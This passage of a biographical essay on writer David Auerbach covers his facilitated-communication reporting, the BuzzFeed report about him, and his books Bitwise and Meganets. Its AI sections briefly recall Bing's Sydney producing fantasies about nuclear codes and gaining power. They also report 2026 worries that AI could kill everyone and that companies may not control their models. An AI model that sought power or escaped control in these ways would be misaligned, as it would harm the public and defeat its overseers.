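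The rest of the article is about schools. In 2012 the Department of Education announced a $24.5 million grant for SWIFT, a program to include disabled pupils in ordinary classrooms. Auerbach went through its staff, advisers and partner organizations, and found the same small group of supporters of facilitated communication in many of these posts, often at the University of New Hampshire. The supporters now tended to call the method "supported typing". He shows convincingly that they held these positions. He has less evidence about what happened in classrooms, and relies mostly on a specialist who said she had lost her job for objecting and a teacher who would not be named. He also treats Facebook connections between officials and supporters as grounds for suspicion, though people who work in the same field are often connected.

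In *Slate article of David Auerbach of November 12, 2015*, Arthur Golden (2016) disputed the science, writing that he had read more than a hundred studies of facilitated communication and could remember none that proved the ideomotor effect. Even if he was right, the tests would still show that facilitators write the messages, and the only open question would be how they come to do so.

A month after the article, the University of New Hampshire's Institute on Disability decided to drop the method. Vyse's *Facilitated Communication* prints the institute's statement, which describes such work as "never a substantial part" of what it did. The timing suggests that Auerbach's article may have contributed, but the statement does not mention him, and other critics were also writing about the institute. Elsewhere the method has survived, as his headline predicted. In April 2026, Why Evolution Is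 True's *NBC and the NYT appear to be duped by a discredited technique* complained about sympathetic coverage by both news organizations.

### The fellowship and the BuzzFeed report

The column ended in 2016, the year New America made Auerbach a fellow. He kept writing for other magazines. *MIT Technology Review* published his article about Google's software for detecting abusive comments in February 2017, and The Daily Beast published one on the far right and science fiction that September.

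On 5 October 2017 BuzzFeed News published a report by Joseph Bernstein, based on internal correspondence from Breitbart News, a right-wing site. Much of the report concerned Milo Yiannopoulos, a former Breitbart editor known for provoking and mocking feminists and the left. It included screenshots of messages in which Auerbach appeared to pass him tips, some about disputes at Wikipedia and one about another person's private life.

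Auerbach disputed what BuzzFeed said about him. In 2018 he told Jo Livingstone of The New Republic that he had compared the screenshots with his own account and that they did not match. He called Yiannopoulos a "harmful troll" and said he had been in touch with him about "a Wikipedia-related scandal".

Both sides therefore agree that the two men were in contact and that Wikipedia came up. They disagree about whether the published messages are genuine, and the screenshots and Auerbach's denial can't settle that. If the messages are genuine, the message about a private person is much harder to defend than a tip about Wikipedia. If they are not, BuzzFeed wrongly accused him of helping someone he says he considered harmful.

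## The two books and his work since

In *Bitwise: A Life in Code* (Pantheon, August 2018), Auerbach argues that computers are too rigid to describe people well. His complaint in *Meganets* (PublicAffairs, March 2023) sounds like the opposite, that large computer networks change too fast for anyone to manage. A chapter of *Bitwise* about raising his daughter anticipates the later book.

### *Bitwise* and the need for categories

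The memoir *Bitwise* recounts the Messenger job and the contest with AOL. Auerbach also uses it to develop the argument of "The Stupidity of Computers" that people come to describe themselves in the fixed categories computers need. In his interview with Penguin Random House, he gives the example of a census with five options for race. The computer can't add a sixth or make an exception, so everyone has to go into one of the five.

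Facebook's reactions work the same way. At the time, a reader could respond to a post by clicking one of six buttons, such as Like, Wow or Haha. An algorithm has trouble interpreting three hundred written comments, but it can easily count clicks, and Facebook can use the count to decide which posts to promote. Auerbach expects broad reactions to crowd out subtle ones because only the broad ones can be counted.

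His main example of people adopting such categories for themselves is the Myers-Briggs personality test, which amateur psychologists developed in the 1940s. It sorts people into sixteen types, each with a four-letter code. *Our Algorithms, Ourselves*, Jo Livingstone's 2018 review in The New Republic, reports his view that the test appeals because sixteen tidy types suit people who want a label, companies that want to assess staff, and computers that need simple data. The test's publisher claims that more than 80 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use it on their employees. Auerbach argues that a label matters much more once someone feeds it into an algorithm, although people wanted such labels before personal computers existed.

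Facebook's advertising system also assigned him labels he had not chosen, classing him as Asian-American in 2017 and African-American in 2018. He didn't know why, but suspected that he had shown some taste or trait that the system associated with black Americans. He adds that even a correct guess would have rested on a stereotype. This is a good example of crude classification, but not of people adopting a category, since Auerbach never started to think of himself as either. The label also wasn't very rigid, since it changed within a year.

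In the chapter "Programming My Child", he jokes that his daughter kept getting "upgrades" out of nowhere. She ate, and she became able to crawl, then stand, then babble. The programmer of an ordinary algorithm has to specify each new ability in advance. Auerbach thinks machine learning is closer to raising a child, because a learning network adjusts itself in response to the people who use it. Its makers can't control its behavior in detail and often can't explain a particular result. He concludes that a parent should guide a child without trying to control her, and he insists that children are far more advanced than any such network. The comparison is fair, but it slightly weakens the rest of his argument, because a system that adjusts itself depends much less on its makers' categories than a census does.

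Most reviewers liked the book. Kapur's New York Times review, *Attempting the Impossible*, called it a thoughtful meditation on technology. Kirkus Reviews praised Auerbach as "the rare engineer" who also knows literature and philosophy. Publishers Weekly called him "a natural teacher" and found his chapter on child-rearing charming.

Livingstone found his analysis solid but complained of a "slightly unfeeling tone", citing a passage on gender. Facebook offered users many gender identities, but only after making them choose male, female or neutral when signing up. Auerbach called this "false nuance" because the company already had the cruder answer, and Livingstone agreed that he had a point. But he also wrote that people may not be using words like "pangender" or "biracial" in fifty years, and she thought him either unaware of how hard people had fought for those words or indifferent to it.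 He told her that he objected to one company having so much power over the categories, which explains his view of Facebook but doesn't answer her complaint. His prediction may well be right, since this vocabulary changes quickly. Still, in a book about how labels constrain people, he could have asked why some people had worked to establish theirs.

Livingstone also linked his tone to the BuzzFeed report, a separate matter. She ended by calling *Bitwise* a "valuable resource", and Auerbach quotes that sentence on his website.

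In 2018 Auerbach described *Bitwise* as the first part of a "triptych" that would move from the personal to the philosophical. The second book would cover artificial intelligence and what it means for humanity, and the third would explore the limits of the human, including how far people can expect to go with technology's help. *Meganets* discusses AI, but its main subject is networks, so it fits the plan for the second book only loosely. On his website Auerbach calls *Meganets* his new book and doesn't mention the triptych.

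### What a meganet is

In a summary of *Meganets* for the Next Big Idea Club, Auerbach defines meganets as "persistent, evolving, and opaque data networks" that control how people see the world. A meganet is persistent because people can't easily remove it from daily life, and opaque because even the company running it can't fully understand it. He counts Facebook, Google, Bitcoin, the online game *Fortnite* and ChatGPT as meganets. Each combines millions of users with the servers and algorithms that respond to them.

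Amazon's recommendations, which Publishers Weekly mentions in its review of *Meganets*, are a simple example. When a customer buys something, Amazon's software uses the purchase to change what it suggests. Some customers buy what it suggests, and those purchases change the suggestions again. An engineer could follow this with one customer, but with hundreds of millions of people acting at once, the system changes again before anyone can work out what the last change did. On his website's page about the book, Auerbach calls this an "ever-tightening feedback loop".

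He names three conditions for it. Volume is the amount of data, velocity is how fast users change it, and virality is the tendency of one change to set off others. Most activity never goes viral, but nobody can predict which activity will.

One of the book's cases comes from *World of Warcraft*, Blizzard's online game. Law & Liberty's 2023 review, *The Digital Forces Commandeering Human Life*, describes how a disease called Corrupted Blood spread through the game in 2005. Blizzard had designed the disease to weaken experienced players while they fought a powerful enemy in one region, and it passed between characters who stood close together. The designers had overlooked the players' pets, which could also catch it. Players dismissed infected pets and summoned them again in crowded places, where the disease spread. Blizzard finally had to reset the game. Auerbach warns that the incident is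 closer to a global financial meltdown than people think.

Another case is GameStop, a struggling chain of video game shops. In January 2021, members of WallStreetBets, a forum on the website Reddit, drove its share price from $17 to about $500. Each rise attracted more buyers and forced investors who had bet on a fall to buy shares to limit their losses, which pushed the price higher. *Interview with David Auerbach and Review of 'Meganets'* quotes his view that this was "a new kind of order", without central controls, rather than sheer chaos.

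In both cases, however, companies intervened successfully. Blizzard reset its game. Robinhood and other brokers restricted purchases of GameStop shares, and the price fell sharply. These cases support a narrower claim than the book's subtitle, "How Digital Forces Beyond Our Control Commandeer Our Daily Lives and Inner Realities". A company may be unable to foresee or steer what its users do, but it can still stop or restrict the system. Auerbach often says only that companies lack "fine-grained control".

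### The objection that companies choose their systems

Bonnie Kristian criticizes this gap in *Digital Appeasement* (The New Atlantis, 2023). She accepts that Facebook may be uncontrollable as a meganet, but argues that it doesn't have to be one. Facebook could show posts in chronological order and regularly delete user data. She points out that the company sometimes declined to demote posts that users had judged "bad for the world" because demoting them reduced engagement, which was a choice made for profit.

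Before the 2020 election, Facebook limited how many people a user could forward a link to at one time. Auerbach takes this as a sign that the company had no more precise tool. Kristian replies that allowing unlimited forwarding had also been a choice. Both can be right, since a company that can't find every false post among billions may still be free to decide how quickly posts spread. But Kristian is more convincing about responsibility, because a company is accountable for choosing to run a system it can't supervise.

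Auerbach came close to answering her in the interview about the book quoted above. He said that everyone could in theory agree to shut down Facebook or ban cryptocurrencies, but that people lack the "coordination or unified will" to do so. This reasonably explains why governments don't act together, but not why Facebook couldn't change its own feed.

Some of his evidence is also weak. He cites a 2020 memo in which Facebook executives wanted to limit the "meme" that the company couldn't control its systems. He argues that they were worried because it was true, but companies try to suppress false rumors too.

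Kristian also doubts that meganets are new, since nobody has ever understood or directed the whole world economy. Auerbach replied in the same interview that a meganet combines people with algorithms and must be complex enough to affect society as the Industrial Revolution did. He thought high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares very rapidly, "probably" qualified. His test is vague, because he offers no way to tell when a system has become that complex.

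The disagreement matters most for systems run by governments. India's Aadhaar scheme gives people a twelve-digit number linked to biometric data, and it accumulates more information as more services use it. Auerbach thinks such systems will spread to the West and that "Big Brother can't be stopped". Kristian thinks it is far too early to give up, especially where voters can still refuse. India's experience gives her some support. The country's Supreme Court did not abolish Aadhaar, but it has restricted the scheme's use, according to Ram Sewak Sharma, an Aadhaar architect quoted by Law & Liberty.

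### Slowing the network down

Auerbach argues that companies should weaken the feedback loop for all content rather than search harder for bad posts, because people are too slow to judge posts and machines are too inaccurate. A company could temporarily lower the ranking of anything that was spreading too fast, make the loudest users less prominent, and add some randomness to its recommendations.

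The randomness would weaken the matching of like with like. Recommendation systems learn what people enjoy and give them more of it, so over time they sort people into groups that rarely encounter a different opinion. Auerbach calls these groups "narrative bunkers" and thinks unfamiliar material could help break them up.

He goes further and proposes that people "pollute" AI systems and large stores of data with random garbage. According to Law & Liberty, his idea is that chaos can neutralize chaos if it pushes in the opposite direction. He admits that his methods will seem to sow confusion and may temporarily put civil liberties at risk. When The Free Press asked him about the garbage data in 2023, he replied that systems needed mechanisms to slow them down and "cause doubt", and that giving people what they want is sometimes a bad idea.

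This is a good argument for variety in a news feed, but not for garbage in a database. A reader can ignore an unexpected article, but false entries in a person's medical or identity record could seriously harm them.

Reviewers disagreed about the remedies too. Kirkus Reviews (2022) wrote that his technical ideas "don't sound persuasive", while Publishers Weekly found them refreshing. Auerbach considers slowing things down the most feasible remedy, although he concedes it wouldn't work for stock trading. It is also the easiest to defend, because nobody has to decide which opinions are acceptable. He says Facebook and TikTok have had more success with such broad measures than with targeting particular content, but he gives no figures in his summary of the book.

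### AI in 2023 and 2026

*Meganets* appeared less than four months after the release of ChatGPT, and interviewers asked Auerbach about AI. In the spring of 2023 he saw it mainly as something that made meganets harder to manage. "The problem isn't AI per se," he told The Free Press that April. AI worked well for chess or voice recognition, he said, but became dangerous when companies connected it to networks of hundreds of millions of people.

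His example was Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, which had produced fantasies about nuclear codes and gaining power. Auerbach thought Sydney could produce them only because people had already written down their nightmares about AI. This shows that a chatbot can echo the text used to train it. The echo becomes a feedback loop only if people write about the chatbot and a company trains the next one on what they wrote.

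In the book he considers the real threat to human freedom to be a network driven by fairly simple computation and "the inscrutable collective impulses of groups of humans", rather than a superpowerful AI like Skynet, the machine in the *Terminator* films. In his summary for the Next Big Idea Club, he adds that nobody can check all the text that goes into a large AI system. That may be acceptable for a news feed, where an irrelevant post does little damage. Where accuracy matters, a company must either find more human checkers than exist or accept unpredictable behavior.

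He did not think much of chatbots' intelligence. He had got ChatGPT to state that five was not a prime number, and he called this "babbling". An open letter that March had proposed a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, but he doubted the pause would achieve much. The letter called for developers to be confident that their systems were safe, and he thought nobody knew what such confidence would mean. He worried less about human extinction than about people using AI to manipulate public debate. Harris (2023) lists deepfakes and the weaknesses of language models among the subjects they discussed in *The Digital Multiverse*, a podcast episode from May.

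By 2026 Auerbach thought AI was much more capable, and he had changed his emphasis on who holds power over it. Auerbach (2026) argues in "The AI revolution will devour Apple", published in the online magazine UnHerd on 10 September, that the phone is becoming a "figurative microphone" through which AI companies collect data. He says private conversations are the valuable new source because the companies have already used the public internet. A company learns from these chats what keeps people engaged and uses this to improve its next model, which attracts more users and conversations. A new company has no such record to learn from.

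The new version of Apple's assistant Siri relies on Google's Gemini model, and Auerbach expects Google to insist on a share of the data. This is a guess, since the terms are private. He also describes the leading companies' advantage as seemingly permanent and out of reach for open-source models, which is an overstatement because the best downloadable models are only some months behind.

His other concern is how companies adjust a model after its initial training. Human reviewers help decide which answers are acceptable, but outsiders know little about how they decide. Auerbach argues that a slant introduced this way is harder to detect than Google's removal of a website from its search results. He mentions suggestive evidence that chatbots nudge people away from political extremes. Such chatbots might help break up narrative bunkers, which he had wanted to do in 2023. He grants that this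 influence may be good for society, but objects to a handful of companies controlling it in secret.

This is a change of emphasis from *Meganets*, where he wrote that people look for where power lies "when it does not lie anywhere". In 2026 he describes the shaping of AI as "ultimately controlled by the company". He partly returns to his older view at the end of the article, where he says that even Google, OpenAI and Anthropic "do not fully know" what they are building, so their power is not entirely their own. He doesn't use the word "meganet", although the cycle of conversations and new models fits his definition well.

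His view of AI's abilities has changed more clearly. He now writes that these systems beat human performance much of the time, and cites OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He also takes the fear of AI more seriously than he did in his article on Roko's basilisk. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Auerbach neither endorses nor dismisses the estimate, but he writes that companies may not have their models "under sufficient control".

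### Newsletter, research and teaching

Auerbach now works as an independent writer. Besides his articles for UnHerd, he publishes Auerstack, a free newsletter about technology, society, literature, philosophy and comics. Reletter's directory entry, *Auerstack*, lists 99 issues in about four years, which is about two a month, so its description of the newsletter as twice weekly can't be right.

The latest issues it lists are all about literature. Two are about Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Ada*, and one introduces criticism of the *Odyssey*. Another is a memorial to the novelist John Crowley, who taught Auerbach writing as an undergraduate. Auerbach recalls that Crowley told the students on the first day of class that he had written six novels, all out of print. Crowley later praised the prose of *Bitwise* for its "generous transparency".

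In 2018 Auerbach was also working on a young adult novel, *A Tale of Six Cities*, and researching the authorship of *Arden of Faversham*, an anonymous Elizabethan play. Scholars disagree about whether Shakespeare wrote part of it. Auerbach was studying quantitative methods that compare measurable features of a text, such as how often certain words appear, with the same features in works by known writers. The research combined his interests in computing and literature, although he says computers handle literary language badly.

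He has also taught the history of computation at the New Centre for Research and Practice and often appeared at its events, according to New America. Law & Liberty described him as teaching there in 2023. Neither source establishes whether he still does.
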